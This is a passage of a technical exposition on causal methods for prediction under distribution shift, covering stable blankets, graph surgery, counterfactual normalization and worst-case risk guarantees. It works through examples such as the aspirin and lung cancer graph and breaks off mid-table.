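Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket to restore invariance when some children of the label $Y$ are shifted. Let $F$ contain every shifted child of $Y$ and all descendants of those children, and let $N$ contain the remaining features. The stable blanket is the smallest set $S \subseteq N$ that d-separates $Y$ from every other feature in $N$, which is the Markov blanket of $Y$ after deleting $F$ from the graph.

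Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, write out its members. With $R = \text{children}(Y) \setminus F$ for the children that remain,

$$SB(Y) = \text{parents}(Y) \,\cup\, R \,\cup\, \big(\text{parents}(R) \setminus \{Y\}\big)$$

In the sprinkler network with the hosed pavement, $F$ contains wet and slippery. Slippery is excluded because it is a descendant of the collider, so conditioning on it also ties the label to the domain. This leaves the label with no children, so the stable blanket is just season. Rain is excluded, even though nothing about it has changed, because it was useful only for interpreting the state of the pavement.

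A shift in a feature that is not a child of the label does not necessarily remove anything from the blanket. In the earlier path $C \to A \leftarrow H \to B \leftarrow Y$, $A$ is shifted but the label's only child, $B$, is not, so the Markov blanket and the stable blanket are both $\{B, H\}$.

The source domain's graph is often enough to find the stable blanket, even if the shifted variables gain new causes in the target domain. Kühne and colleagues study people who see a predictor and change their own features in response, perhaps based on variables that did not influence those features before. They prove that the stable blanket stays the same if the new causes are neither the label nor members of $F$, and the new arrows create no cycle. The label and its remaining children are unshifted, so they keep the same parents. But if the label becomes a cause of a shifted variable, that variable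 is now a shifted child, and the analyst must add it to $F$.

### Why it is invariant and most predictive

The proof of invariance extends the earlier proof for the parents. The parents again block every path from $C$ that reaches $Y$ through them, so only the paths through a child remain.

- If the path leaves $Y$ through a child in $R$, then either the child is the middle of a chain and blocks the path, or the next variable is a co-parent, which blocks it. The co-parent cannot be $C$, because children in $R$ are not shifted.
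- If it leaves $Y$ through a child in $F$, it contains a collider, as before, and the first one after $Y$ is that child or one of its descendants. It and all its descendants are in $F$, so none of them is in the stable blanket, and the path stays blocked.

The proof that no other subset does better takes three more steps. First, any subset that passes the d-separation test lies inside $N$, because conditioning on a member of $F$ would open a path $C \to K \leftarrow Y$ that has no other node to block it. Second, the best predictor from all of $N$ has an expected squared error no higher than the best predictor from any smaller subset of $N$. Third, given the stable blanket, the rest of $N$ contains no information about the label, so the stable blanket achieves the same error as $N$.

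The first step covers only subsets that pass the graphical test, but a subset can be invariant without passing it. Suppose both children in the running example shifted, with $X_2 := Y + c + \varepsilon_2$ and $X_3 := Y - c + \varepsilon_3$. The shifts cancel in the sum $X_2 + X_3$, so the best predictor from all three features is their average in every domain, with error 1/3. The stable blanket contains only $X_1$, which gives error 1. Faithfulness rules out such cancellations, and Kühne and colleagues add it as a condition when they derive Pfister and colleagues' theorem from their own. An analyst who relied on the cancellation would be assuming that the two shifts stay equal and opposite in every future domain.

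Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is optimal for the error averaged over domains. Kühne and colleagues prove the stronger result that no predictor using only features in $N$, whatever its form, has a lower expected loss than the stable blanket in any domain. Their result covers squared error and other losses for which the mean is the best prediction, including log loss for a binary label. The stable blanket is therefore never worse than the label's parents. Neither theorem implies that it beats predictors that use features in $F$.

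### The running example in numbers

The Markov blanket contains the stable blanket, which contains the label's parents. Pfister and colleagues point out that the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket when nothing shifts, and only the parents when every variable except the label shifts. Shifting every child is enough to reduce it to the parents, since shifts in the parents do not affect it.

In the running graph, the label's only parent is $X_1$, the stable blanket is $\{X_1, X_3\}$ and the Markov blanket is $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$. The source errors for these three sets, listed in the earlier table, follow from a rule for combining independent normal measurements. If precision is 1 divided by variance, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the separate precisions.

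- Given $X_1$, the label is $X_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, which has variance 1. The error from the parents is therefore 1.
- $X_3$ is a reading of $Y$ with noise variance 1. Adding it raises the precision from 1 to 2, so the error from the stable blanket is 1/2.
- In the source domain, $X_2$ is another such reading. The precision rises to 3, and the error from the Markov blanket is 1/3.

All these readings have equal precision, so the best predictor is their average. When $X_2$ shifts by $c$ in the target domain, the Markov-blanket predictor makes the error

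$$Y - \tfrac{1}{3}(X_1 + X_2 + X_3) = \tfrac{1}{3}(\varepsilon_Y - \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3 - c)$$

The three noise terms contribute $3/9$ to the mean squared error and the shift contributes $c^2/9$, which gives the table's target error of $1/3 + c^2/9$. This exceeds the stable blanket's error of 1/2 when $|c|$ is more than about 1.22, and the parents' error of 1 when $|c|$ is more than about 2.45. Between those two values, dropping both children is worse than keeping both, and dropping only the shifted child is the best of the three choices.

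If neither child shifts, drawing an arrow from $C$ to $X_2$ as a precaution raises the error from 1/3 to 1/2, and drawing one to $X_3$ as well raises it to 1.

### What pooled least squares does with unstable features

Pooled least squares, which fits one linear predictor to all the source domains together, gives the shifted feature less weight but does not drop it, as the earlier two-feature case showed. Now take all three features, and suppose that $c$ averages zero across the source domains, with variance $V$. In the pooled data the shift acts like extra noise in $X_2$, raising its noise variance from 1 to $1+V$. Least squares weights each reading by its precision, which gives

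$$\hat Y = \frac{(1+V)(X_1 + X_3) + X_2}{3 + 2V}$$

With $V = 0$ this is the Markov-blanket predictor. As $V$ grows, the predictor approaches the stable-blanket one. In a target domain with shift $c$, its mean squared error is

$$\frac{2(1+V)^2 + 1 + c^2}{(3+2V)^2}$$

This is below 1/2 whenever $c^2 < 3/2 + 2V$. Pooled least squares therefore beats the stable blanket in this example when the target shift is about as large as the typical source shift ($c^2 \approx V$). With $V = 8$, the typical source shift is 2.8, and the stable blanket does better only when the target shift exceeds 4.2. Pfister and colleagues likewise expect enforcing stability to help when the source shifts are weaker than the target shifts.

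They also give a general limit result for linear models. The pooled least-squares estimate equals the true coefficients of the parents plus a correction, in which each child's contribution is divided by the variance of its noise. Shifts increase that variance. If each source of shift enters one feature and its effects never cancel, the coefficient of every feature outside the stable blanket tends to zero as the variance of the shifts tends to infinity. Collecting more cases from the same domains does not help, because the limit is in the strength of the shifts, not the sample size.

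The result needs a condition that they do not state: any child of the label that descends from a shifted child must itself be shifted. Otherwise it can fail, as in this model with a shifted child $K$ and an unshifted child $L$:

$$Y := \varepsilon_Y, \qquad K := Y + c + \varepsilon_K, \qquad L := Y + K + \varepsilon_L$$

The difference $L - K = Y + \varepsilon_L$ is a noisy measurement of the label that the shift does not affect. If all the noise variances are 1, pooled least squares converges to $(L-K)/2$ as the shifts grow, so neither coefficient tends to zero. This predictor has an error of 1/2 in every domain. The stable blanket is empty because $L$ is a descendant of $K$, so a predictor restricted to it uses no features and has an error of 1.

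### Bounds from several data sets

The graph may be unknown while several labelled data sets are available, each from an experiment that set different variables by hand. Yu and colleagues look for the most predictive subset that is invariant across such data sets, without knowing which variables each experiment manipulated. They assume faithfulness and that no experiment manipulated the label, and they bound the answer from both sides:

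$$\text{parents}(Y) \subseteq S \subseteq \text{Markov blanket}(Y)$$

The upper bound is attained if no experiment manipulated a child of the label. The description of the parents as the minimal invariant set is too strong, since $\{X_3\}$ is invariant in the running example but does not contain the parent $X_1$. The lower bound holds for the most predictive invariant subset, because the stable blanket always contains the parents, but not for invariant subsets in general.

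The bounds narrow the search if the analyst can find the Markov blanket. Intervening on a child of the label removes the arrow from the label to it, so the child drops out of the blanket in that data set, along with any co-parents linked to the label only through that child. Yu and colleagues prove that the union of the blankets from the separate data sets is the full Markov blanket if each manipulated variable was left alone in at least one data set. Otherwise the union may be incomplete, but it still contains the parents.

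They test this on ALARM, a simulated patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. Heart rate has one parent, four children and three co-parents, so searching only its blanket cuts the number of subsets from about 69 billion to 256. They manipulated randomly chosen members of the blanket and trained three kinds of classifier on five or ten data sets. On a new manipulated data set, classifiers using only the true parent averaged between 89% and 91% accuracy, while those using the true Markov blanket averaged between 72% and 88%. This agrees with the theory that the full blanket is unsafe when the label's children may shift. Their search algorithm scored between 91% and 95%, but its last step picks the subset with the highest accuracy on the test data, so those scores are too favourable to compare with the others.

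### Hidden variables

Hidden common causes can enlarge the Markov blanket. In the graph $A \leftrightarrow B \leftrightarrow Y$, $B$ shares a hidden cause with the label $Y$, so it belongs in the blanket. $B$ is also a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path to $A$, and $A$ belongs in the blanket too. The same argument applies along any chain of two-headed arrows. A variable's district consists of the variable itself and every variable connected to it by such a chain. Xiang gives the Markov blanket as the label's district, the districts of the label's children, and the parents of every variable in those districts, excluding the label itself.

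The blanket then fails to block a path from $C$ to $Y$ if every variable between them is a collider, as in $C \to A \leftrightarrow B \leftarrow Y$. To block the path, the analyst must leave out one of the colliders and all its descendants. In this example, either $A$ or $B$ can be the collider left out. Without hidden variables there is no such choice, because the only paths of this kind are $C \to K \leftarrow Y$, and the analyst must leave out the shifted child $K$. Xiang calls the label's Markov blanket among the remaining variables a stable frontier, and calls it a stable blanket only if every permitted choice leads to the same frontier. In one of Xiang's examples, two choices lead to $\{X_1, X_3, X_4, X_5, X_8\}$ and $\{X_1, X_5, X_6, X_7\}$, neither of which contains the other.

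Kühne and colleagues show that the graph may not determine which frontier predicts better. This can happen if we add a feature $D$ to the path:

$$C \to A \leftrightarrow B \leftarrow Y, \qquad A \to D \leftrightarrow Y$$

Leaving out $A$ also removes its descendant $D$ and gives the frontier $\{B\}$. Leaving out $B$ gives $\{A, D\}$. Let $B := aY + \varepsilon_B$ and $D := A + \varepsilon_D$, where $Y$ and both noise terms have variance 1, and let the correlation between $\varepsilon_D$ and $Y$ be 0.6. The error from $\{B\}$ is $1/(1+a^2)$, and the error from $\{A, D\}$ is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. When $a = 1$, $\{B\}$ has an error of 0.5 and is better. When $a = 0.5$, its error is 0.8 and $\{A, D\}$ is better. Xiang suggests leaving out the collider farthest from the label, because this may keep more informative features, but in this graph that rule selects $\{B\}$ whatever the value of $a$.

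Kühne and colleagues extend the earlier guarantee by proving that, once the analyst has made the choice, the frontier has the lowest expected loss in every domain among predictors that use only the retained features. They apply the construction to a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a coloured lamp and several light sensors. They predict a label derived from one infrared sensor while two other sensors may shift. The sensors remained correlated at fixed lamp settings, so the team added a hidden common cause, such as background light, to the graph. The stable blanket then includes the lamp setting and two unshifted sensors, which carry information about the hidden cause. If the lamp were the only common cause of the readings, the stable blanket would be the lamp setting alone.

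Sometimes no subset of features d-separates the domain from the label. This happens in the mouse example when a hidden variable affects both $X_1$ and $Y$, because conditioning on $X_1$ opens one path from the domain to the label and omitting it leaves another open.

### Feedback loops

Some systems contain causal cycles, such as price and supply influencing each other. Xiang treats all the variables that influence one another through a loop as one group, a strongly connected component, and replaces d-separation with σ-separation. Under σ-separation, conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path only if one of the variable's outgoing arrows on that path leads out of its group.

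The earlier formulas then apply to groups instead of single variables. The Markov blanket contains the rest of the label's group, the groups of its children, and the parents of all these groups. To find the stable blanket, the analyst removes any child's group that has a shifted member, along with all the group's descendants. One shift can therefore remove many features. In Xiang's example with ten features, the Markov blanket has eight members and the stable blanket has three. The result is always unique, unlike with hidden variables. For graphs with both loops and hidden variables, Xiang extends the groups to include variables linked by chains of loops and two-headed arrows.

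These results assume that no shift acts directly on the label's group. Suppose the label is a price, and a new policy directly shifts supply, which forms a loop with price. On the path $C \to \text{supply} \to \text{price}$, the arrow out of supply stays inside the loop, so conditioning on supply does not block the path. Leaving supply out does not block it either, so again no feature subset passes the graphical test for invariance.

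## When no feature subset is enough: interventional and counterfactual predictors

In some graphs the only invariant subset is the empty one, which gives every case the same prediction, and in others no subset is invariant. A stable predictor may still exist, because a predictor can use features in ways other than conditioning on them.

### Aspirin and an unrecorded cause

Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer ($Y$) from two features: whether a patient has chest pain ($X$) and whether the patient takes aspirin ($A$). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking ($K$) raises the risk of lung cancer and of heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. The data do not show who smokes, and prescribing habits differ between hospitals. With $C$ still standing for the domain node, the graph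 is

$$K \to Y, \qquad K \to A, \qquad Y \to X, \qquad A \to X, \qquad C \to A$$

Two paths connect the domain to the label: $C \to A \leftarrow K \to Y$ and $C \to A \to X \leftarrow Y$. Without conditioning, the colliders $A$ and $X$ block them. Conditioning on aspirin opens the first path. Conditioning on chest pain opens both, because $X$ is the collider on the second path and a descendant of the collider on the first. Conditioning on both features leaves the first path open. If the data included smoking, all three features together would be invariant. Since it doesn't, the only invariant set is the empty one, and the predictor is the overall cancer rate, $P(Y)$.

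This discards useful information, because cancer and aspirin affect chest pain the same way at every hospital. Only the association between aspirin prescriptions and smoking differs between hospitals.

### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy and colleagues remove that part with a method they call the graph surgery estimator. It predicts as if someone had directly assigned each patient's aspirin use, at the value the patient actually has. Nobody's treatment changes, because the intervention is only a step in the calculation:

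1. Write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms. Only the factor for aspirin depends on the hospital.

$$P(K)\,P(Y \mid K)\,P_C(A \mid K)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$$

2. Intervene on aspirin. This deletes its factor, and in the graph it deletes the arrows $K \to A$ and $C \to A$.

$$P(K, Y, X \mid do(A)) = P(K)\,P(Y \mid K)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$$

3. Sum over the unrecorded variable, smoking.

$$P(Y, X \mid do(A)) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$$

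4. Divide by the total over all values of the label, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

$$P(Y \mid X, do(A)) = \frac{P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y, A)}{\sum_y P(y)\,P(X \mid y, A)}$$

Step 2 treats changing the equations and changing the graph as the same operation, which *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves correct for acyclic models.

The source data are enough to estimate both factors in the result. An ordinary predictor that uses both features is proportional to $P(Y \mid A)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$, so surgery only replaces $P(Y \mid A)$ with $P(Y)$. The resulting predictor still uses aspirin to interpret chest pain, but it no longer uses a prescription as evidence of smoking.

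In an invented example, half of all patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so the overall rate is 10%. Among patients who take aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The table gives the probability of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, at three hospitals with different prescribing habits.

| Smokers among aspirin takers | True probability | Ordinary predictor | Surgery | Empty set |
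|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (source) | 49% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 28% | 49% | 40% | 10% |

The surgery predictor matches the true frequencies exactly at the second hospital, where prescribing is unrelated to smoking, but not at the other two, including the source hospital. Stability is therefore weaker here than for feature subsets. A surgery predictor is the same function in every domain but, unlike a predictor from an invariant subset, it is not guaranteed to match the true frequencies in any of them.

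### What the identification algorithm checks

The same idea works for any set $M$ of shifted features. Every arrow out of $C$ enters a member of $M$, so intervening on all of $M$ deletes those arrows and disconnects the domain from everything else. However, source data do not always determine the resulting distribution, because two causal models with the same graph can produce the same distribution of recorded variables but different distributions under an intervention. An interventional distribution is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it.

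To check this, Subbaswamy and colleagues use the existing ID algorithm. It works on the latent projection and its districts, the groups of variables that two-headed arrows connect. The algorithm removes variables from the joint distribution one at a time, and it may remove a variable $V$ only if none of $V$'s children is in $V$'s district. To remove $V$, it divides the distribution by the factor for that district and multiplies by the same factor summed over $V$.

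In the aspirin graph, unrecorded smoking becomes the arrow $A \leftrightarrow Y$, so the districts are $\{A, Y\}$ and $\{X\}$. Aspirin's only child is chest pain, which is in the other district. The algorithm can therefore remove aspirin, and the result matches step 3:

$$P(Y, X \mid do(A)) = \frac{P(A, Y, X)}{P(A, Y)} \sum_a P(a, Y) = P(X \mid Y, A)\,P(Y)$$

This answer depends on what the graph leaves out. Heart disease can cause chest pain and is also why doctors prescribe the aspirin. If the data don't record heart disease, the graph also needs the arrow $A \leftrightarrow X$, which puts aspirin and chest pain in the same district. The algorithm then fails because we can't use the data to separate the pain relief that aspirin provides from doctors' tendency to give it to people whose hearts cause them pain. That leaves only the overall cancer rate to use as the prediction.

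Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) prove in *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* that a conditional query of this kind is unidentifiable exactly when the graph contains a structure called a hedge. The simplest hedge is a pair of variables joined by both a directed and a two-headed arrow, as in $A \to X$ with $A \leftrightarrow X$.

The full surgery procedure goes through every subset $Z$ of the unshifted features and runs the ID algorithm on $P(Y \mid Z, do(M))$. It fits a predictor for each identifiable case and returns the one with the lowest error on held-back source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove two theorems about it:

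- Soundness: any predictor that the procedure returns is stable. Each candidate intervenes on at least all of $M$, which cuts every arrow from the domain, and the ID algorithm's formulas are correct.
- Completeness: if the procedure fails, no stable surgery predictor exists. The search covers every candidate, and the ID algorithm finds a formula whenever there is one.

The procedure is complete only for predictors of this form, so when it fails, a stable predictor of another kind may still exist. The search is also slow when there are many features. Lee and colleagues propose a faster algorithm, which Kühne and colleagues describe as a greedy search that runs in polynomial time. In simulated and semi-synthetic tests, Lee and colleagues' algorithm was considerably faster than the exhaustive search and predicted about as well.

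### Why surgery covers more problems than subset selection

Any subset $S$ that passes the d-separation test gives a predictor that surgery can also produce. The proof has two cases for each shifted feature $V$, which has an arrow $C \to V$.

- $V$ is in $S$. If an open path from the label ended in an arrow into $V$, then $V$ would be a collider between that path and $C \to V$. Conditioning on $V$ would connect the domain to the label, and $S$ would not pass the test. So there is no such path, and conditioning on $V$ gives the same prediction as intervening on it.
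- $V$ is not in $S$. If $V$ affected the label along an open path, the domain would affect it too, through $V$. So there is no such path, and intervening on $V$ changes nothing.

Therefore $P(Y \mid S) = P(Y \mid W, do(M))$, where $W$ contains the unshifted members of $S$. In the running example, surgery intervenes on $X_2$ and conditions on $X_1$ and $X_3$. Cutting the arrows into $X_2$ disconnects it from the label, so the predictor is the same as the one from the stable blanket, $\{X_1, X_3\}$.

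Surgery can do better than the stable blanket even when there are no hidden variables. In the earlier example with a shifted child $K$ and an unshifted child $L := Y + K + \varepsilon_L$, the stable blanket was empty, although $(L - K)/2$ predicts the label equally well in every domain. Surgery finds this predictor because $P(Y \mid L, do(K))$ is proportional to $P(Y)\,P(L \mid Y, K)$, which depends on $L$ and $K$ only through $L - K$. For graphs without hidden variables, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that the full surgery predictor, which conditions on every unshifted feature, reduces to ordinary conditioning exactly when no unshifted child of the label descends from a shifted child.

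Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that surgery succeeds on a strict superset of the problems that subset selection can solve. They cite the aspirin graph as proof, but the empty set is invariant there, so that example shows only that surgery can use features when subset selection can't. A stronger example is the front-door graph:

$$C \to X_1 \to X_2 \to Y, \qquad X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$$

Here not even the empty set is invariant. Conditioning on neither feature leaves the chain open, and conditioning on either one opens $C \to X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$. Surgery gives

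$$P(Y \mid X_2, do(X_1)) = \sum_{x} P(Y \mid x, X_2)\,P(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the values of $X_1$. The formula averages over the source distribution of $X_1$, so a patient's own value of $X_1$ does not affect the prediction.

Surgery can also help when the label's own mechanism shifts, a case in which no feature subset works. Suppose that hospitals prescribe aspirin in the same way, but that smoking causes lung cancer more often in some regions than in others. The arrow from the domain then enters $Y$ instead of $A$. The procedure deletes the arrows into the label and keeps those that leave it, which gives

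$$\frac{P(X \mid Y, A)}{\sum_y P(X \mid y, A)}$$

This is stable, but it omits the cancer rate and so in effect assumes that half of all patients have cancer. With the numbers used earlier, a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain gets a probability of $0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)$, or 86%, whereas the surgery predictor gave 40%. Such a score may help rank patients by risk, but turning it into a sensible probability requires information about the cancer rate in the target domain.

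Surgery fails in the mouse example if a hidden variable affects both $X_1$ and $Y$. The drug shifts $X_1$, and the hidden variable adds a two-headed arrow between $X_1$ and $Y$ alongside the directed one. Intervening on $Y$ as well would remove this obstacle, but the only other feature, $X_3$, is also shifted, so no stable information remains.

### Three ways to remove an unstable arrow

A shift may affect only one of the arrows into a variable. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues rank three operations by how precisely they can remove the influence of such an unstable arrow.

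**Conditioning** blocks paths but deletes no arrows. Their example is a model that learned from hospital data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which protected them. In simplified form, the graph is

$$\text{asthma} \to \text{intensive care} \to \text{death}, \qquad \text{asthma} \to \text{death}$$

The first arrow is unstable because it depends on admission policy. If the data include intensive care, conditioning on both it and asthma gives a stable prediction. In the aspirin graph, however, conditioning on either feature opens a path through the unstable arrow, so the analyst has to drop both.

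**Intervening** deletes every arrow into a variable. In the aspirin graph this is precise enough, because the only cause of aspirin use in the graph, apart from the domain, is smoking:

$$K \to A \to X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow K \quad \text{becomes} \quad A \to X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow K$$

**Counterfactuals** can delete a single arrow. Consider a graph in which only $Y \to Z$ is unstable:

$$X \to Y, \qquad Y \to Z, \qquad Y \leftrightarrow Z$$

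Intervening on $Z$ deletes both arrows into it, including the stable link through a hidden common cause. The counterfactual $Z(Y{=}0)$ is the value $Z$ would have had if the label had been 0 and everything else had stayed the same. It removes only $Y \to Z$, so $P(Y \mid X, Z(Y{=}0))$ still uses the hidden link. But this particular counterfactual can't be used for prediction, because calculating it requires the value of the label.

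Surgery can express every stable prediction that conditioning can, and counterfactuals can express every one that surgery can. Each step up also requires more knowledge. Conditioning uses the graph only to choose features, whereas surgery derives its formula from the graph, so a hidden cause missing from the graph can make the formula wrong. Surgery also needs suitable source cases, because we cannot estimate $P(X \mid Y, A)$ for cancer patients on aspirin if the source data contain none. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) relaxes the need for a complete graph by applying surgery to a partial one learned from data. Counterfactuals need everything that surgery needs, plus assumptions about the form of the equations.

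### Counterfactual normalization

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) turns the third level into a practical method. In its example, a hospital uses blood pressure ($B$) to screen for meningitis ($Y$). Both meningitis and beta blockers ($A$), which doctors prescribe for heart disease, can make blood pressure drop dangerously. The graph has the same shape as the aspirin graph because smoking is again an unrecorded cause of both the label and the prescriptions, and prescribing varies between hospitals.

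The method estimates what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. In the linear case, the analyst fits $B = w_1 Y + w_2 A$ plus noise to source data, calculates $B - \hat w_2 A$ for every patient, and trains a predictor on that adjusted value. The adjustment does not use the label, so it also works for new patients. In the graph, it splits blood pressure into two nodes, with $B_0$ for the untreated value:

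$$Y \to B_0 \to B \leftarrow A$$

Conditioning on $B_0$ opens no path from the domain, because $B_0$ is not a descendant of $A$. This adjustment works when every unstable path reaches the feature through its recorded parents. If an unstable path leaves the feature through one of its children, the adjusted feature is still connected to that path.

The adjustment assumes that the causes of blood pressure have additive effects, so that the drug lowers it by the same amount whether or not the patient has meningitis. The effects need not be linear; in one of the simulations, the effect of treatment decays exponentially with time. In this graph, making this additional assumption has no benefit over using surgery. When the effects are additive, $P(B \mid Y, A)$ depends on the two features only through the adjusted value, so surgery gives the same predictor, and it would also work if the effects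 were not additive.

Additivity is more useful where surgery fails. In the earlier aspirin graph, unrecorded heart disease causes both prescriptions and chest pain. If chest pain is a numerical score, and a randomized trial has measured how much aspirin lowers it, the analyst can subtract that effect, provided it is the same for everyone. The adjusted score is then a stable feature, even though the analyst could not have estimated the size of the effect from the source data alone.

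Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on two simulated hospitals where a chronic condition was positively associated with the disease at one and negatively at the other. They measured accuracy by the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. This probability fell from 0.95 at the source hospital to 0.80 at the target for a model using the original features, but was 0.96 at the source and 0.97 at the target for a model using only the adjusted feature. When they added random errors to the true adjusted values, the model using only the adjusted feature still did better at the target hospital than a model that kept the unstable features if the errors were small, but did worse if they were large.

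They also used the records of 27,633 hospital patients, 388 of whom had sepsis related to blood clotting. To create a shift, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a sign of sepsis. They compared the models by average precision-recall score, a measure that penalizes false alarms. On data with the same bias, the model with the original features scored higher than the adjusted model, at 0.45 against 0.38. On unbiased data, the adjusted model scored higher, at 0.30 against 0.24. The patient records were real, but the researchers designed the shift to be the kind that the method removes.

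## When an invariant subset is the best choice

In the running example, $\{X_1\}$ is invariant and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ is the most accurate invariant subset, but a predictor that also uses the shifted feature $X_2$ could still be better. One way to compare such predictors is by worst-case risk, the largest expected loss a predictor has in any domain that the assumptions allow. Which predictor has the lower worst-case risk depends on how large the shift $c$ can be. If $c$ always lies between −1 and 1, the average of all three features has an error of at most 4/9, compared with 1/2 for $\{X_1, X_3\}$. If $c$ can take any value, the average's error has no upper limit.

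Three claims about a subset need separate proofs: that it is invariant, that no other invariant subset is more accurate, and that no predictor of any kind has a lower worst-case risk. For graphs without hidden variables, the stable blanket is invariant and the most accurate subset that passes the d-separation test. Whether it also has the lowest worst-case risk depends on which shifts can occur.

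Most proofs about worst-case risk use the same argument. Suppose a predictor has the lowest possible risk in some permitted domain, and its risk is no higher in any other permitted domain. Every other predictor has at least as high a risk in the first domain, so none has a lower worst-case risk.

### A guarantee for every invariant subset

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, for any invariant subset $S$, no continuous function of the features has a lower worst-case squared error than $f_S$, the best predictor based on $S$ in the source domain. The worst case is over all target distributions that have the same $P(Y \mid S)$ as the source domain and satisfy a technical condition on densities.

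To prove this, we take any distribution in the family and build a second one that has the same joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$, but with the remaining features drawn independently of both. The second distribution is also in the family, because $P(Y \mid S)$ has not changed. The remaining features now add no information about $Y$, so $f_S$ is the best possible predictor, and its error is the same as under the original distribution.

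The theorem's weakness is that the choice of $S$ determines the family of distributions it covers. All four invariant subsets in the running example get the same guarantee, including the empty set, whose error is four times that of $\{X_1, X_3\}$. The empty set's family contains every distribution with the same $P(Y)$, even those in which $X_1$ is unrelated to the label. The graph rules out this last kind of distribution because the label's mechanism is fixed, but if it could occur, a constant prediction would be the safest choice. Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to classification and also object that it may protect against shifts that cannot occur and does not show which invariant subset to use.

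### Guarantees for the domains a graph allows

A selection diagram can fix the family before anyone chooses a predictor. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider all distributions that result from changing the shifted mechanisms in any way and leaving the others alone. If the full surgery predictor, which uses every unshifted feature, is identifiable, they give two conditions under which it has the lowest worst-case squared error of all continuous predictors:

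- it equals $P(Y \mid W)$ for some subset $W$ of the features, so that surgery reduces to ordinary feature selection;
- it does not depend on the values of the shifted features, as in the front-door graph.

Both proofs construct a domain in which the shifted features no longer depend on their causes. Conditioning and intervening then give the same result, so the surgery predictor is optimal in that domain.

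The second condition is not sufficient as stated, because the surgery predictor's error may be higher in some other domain. Take the front-door graph $C \to X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ with $X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$. Let the hidden common cause $U$ take three equally likely values, and let $X_2$ be a copy of $X_1$ that is wrong 5% of the time. The label depends on $X_2$ and $U$ as follows:

| | $U=1$ | $U=2$ | $U=3$ |
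|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ when $X_2 = 0$ | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| $Y$ when $X_2 = 1$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each row averages zero, so the surgery predictor is always 0. In a domain where $X_1$ is 1 exactly when $U = 1$, its mean squared error is about 2.73. A predictor that gives 0.5 when $X_2 = 1$ and 0 otherwise never has a squared error above 2.25. The proof does not account for how a new mechanism for $X_1$ can change which values of $X_2$ and $U$ occur together. If $U$ adds the same amount to the label whatever the value of $X_2$, the surgery predictor has the same error in every domain and the problem disappears.

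For graphs without hidden variables, Kühne and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors under two assumptions. First, no unshifted child of the label descends from a shifted child. Second, for every permitted domain there is another in which all the label's shifted children are independent noise and every other mechanism is the same. In the noisy domain, the features outside the stable blanket add no information about the label, so the stable blanket predictor is the best one. Its error is the same in both domains because neither the label nor any feature in the stable blanket descends from a shifted child.

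Kühne and colleagues give a medical case where this is plausible. The label is a health outcome, and its children are sensor readings or questionnaires that patients fill in. The assumptions would hold if patients could replace all of these with random values without affecting anything else. They would fail if patients could only exaggerate by a few points, because an exaggerated answer would still contain information about the patient's health.

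These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, no value of $c$ turns $X_2$ into noise, yet $\{X_1, X_3\}$ still has the lowest worst-case risk if $c$ is unlimited. Suppose $c$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $V$. The lowest average risk any predictor can achieve is then $(1+V)/(3+2V)$, which approaches 1/2 as $V$ grows. A predictor's worst-case risk is at least as large as its average risk, so no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 1/2.

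### One graph with two different answers

The graphical assumption rules out the earlier graph in which an unshifted child $L$ of the label descends from a shifted child $K$:

$$C \to K \leftarrow Y, \qquad K \to L \leftarrow Y$$

In one example by Kühne and colleagues, the label is a fair coin coded 0 or 1. $L$ copies the label exactly when $K = 0$ and is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ when $K = 1$. The domain may set $K$ by any rule, including one that depends on the label. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor is a constant.

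The constant predictor gives a probability of 1/2 and has a squared error of 1/4. A better predictor trusts $L$ completely when $K = 0$. When $K = 1$, it gives the value that $L$ indicates a probability of $1-p$. Its expected squared error in that case is

$$(1-p)\,p^2 + p\,(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

The error is zero when $K = 0$, so the average error is at most $p(1-p)$ in every domain. With $p = 0.1$, this bound is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket. The domain controls $K$, but it cannot make $L$ a copy with an error rate above $p$. The better predictor is also the surgery predictor, $P(Y \mid L, do(K))$.

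With different mechanisms on the same graph, surgery can be the worse choice. In another of Kühne and colleagues' examples, $Y$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $K = 0$, $L$ is a coin toss unrelated to the label. When $K = 1$, $L$ is 1 if $Y$ is 0 or 1, and 0 if $Y$ is −1. The surgery predictor is therefore 0 when $K = 0$, 1/2 when $K = L = 1$, and −1 when $K = 1$ and $L = 0$. Its squared error depends on the label and $K$:

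| $Y$ | Error if $K=0$ | Error if $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|
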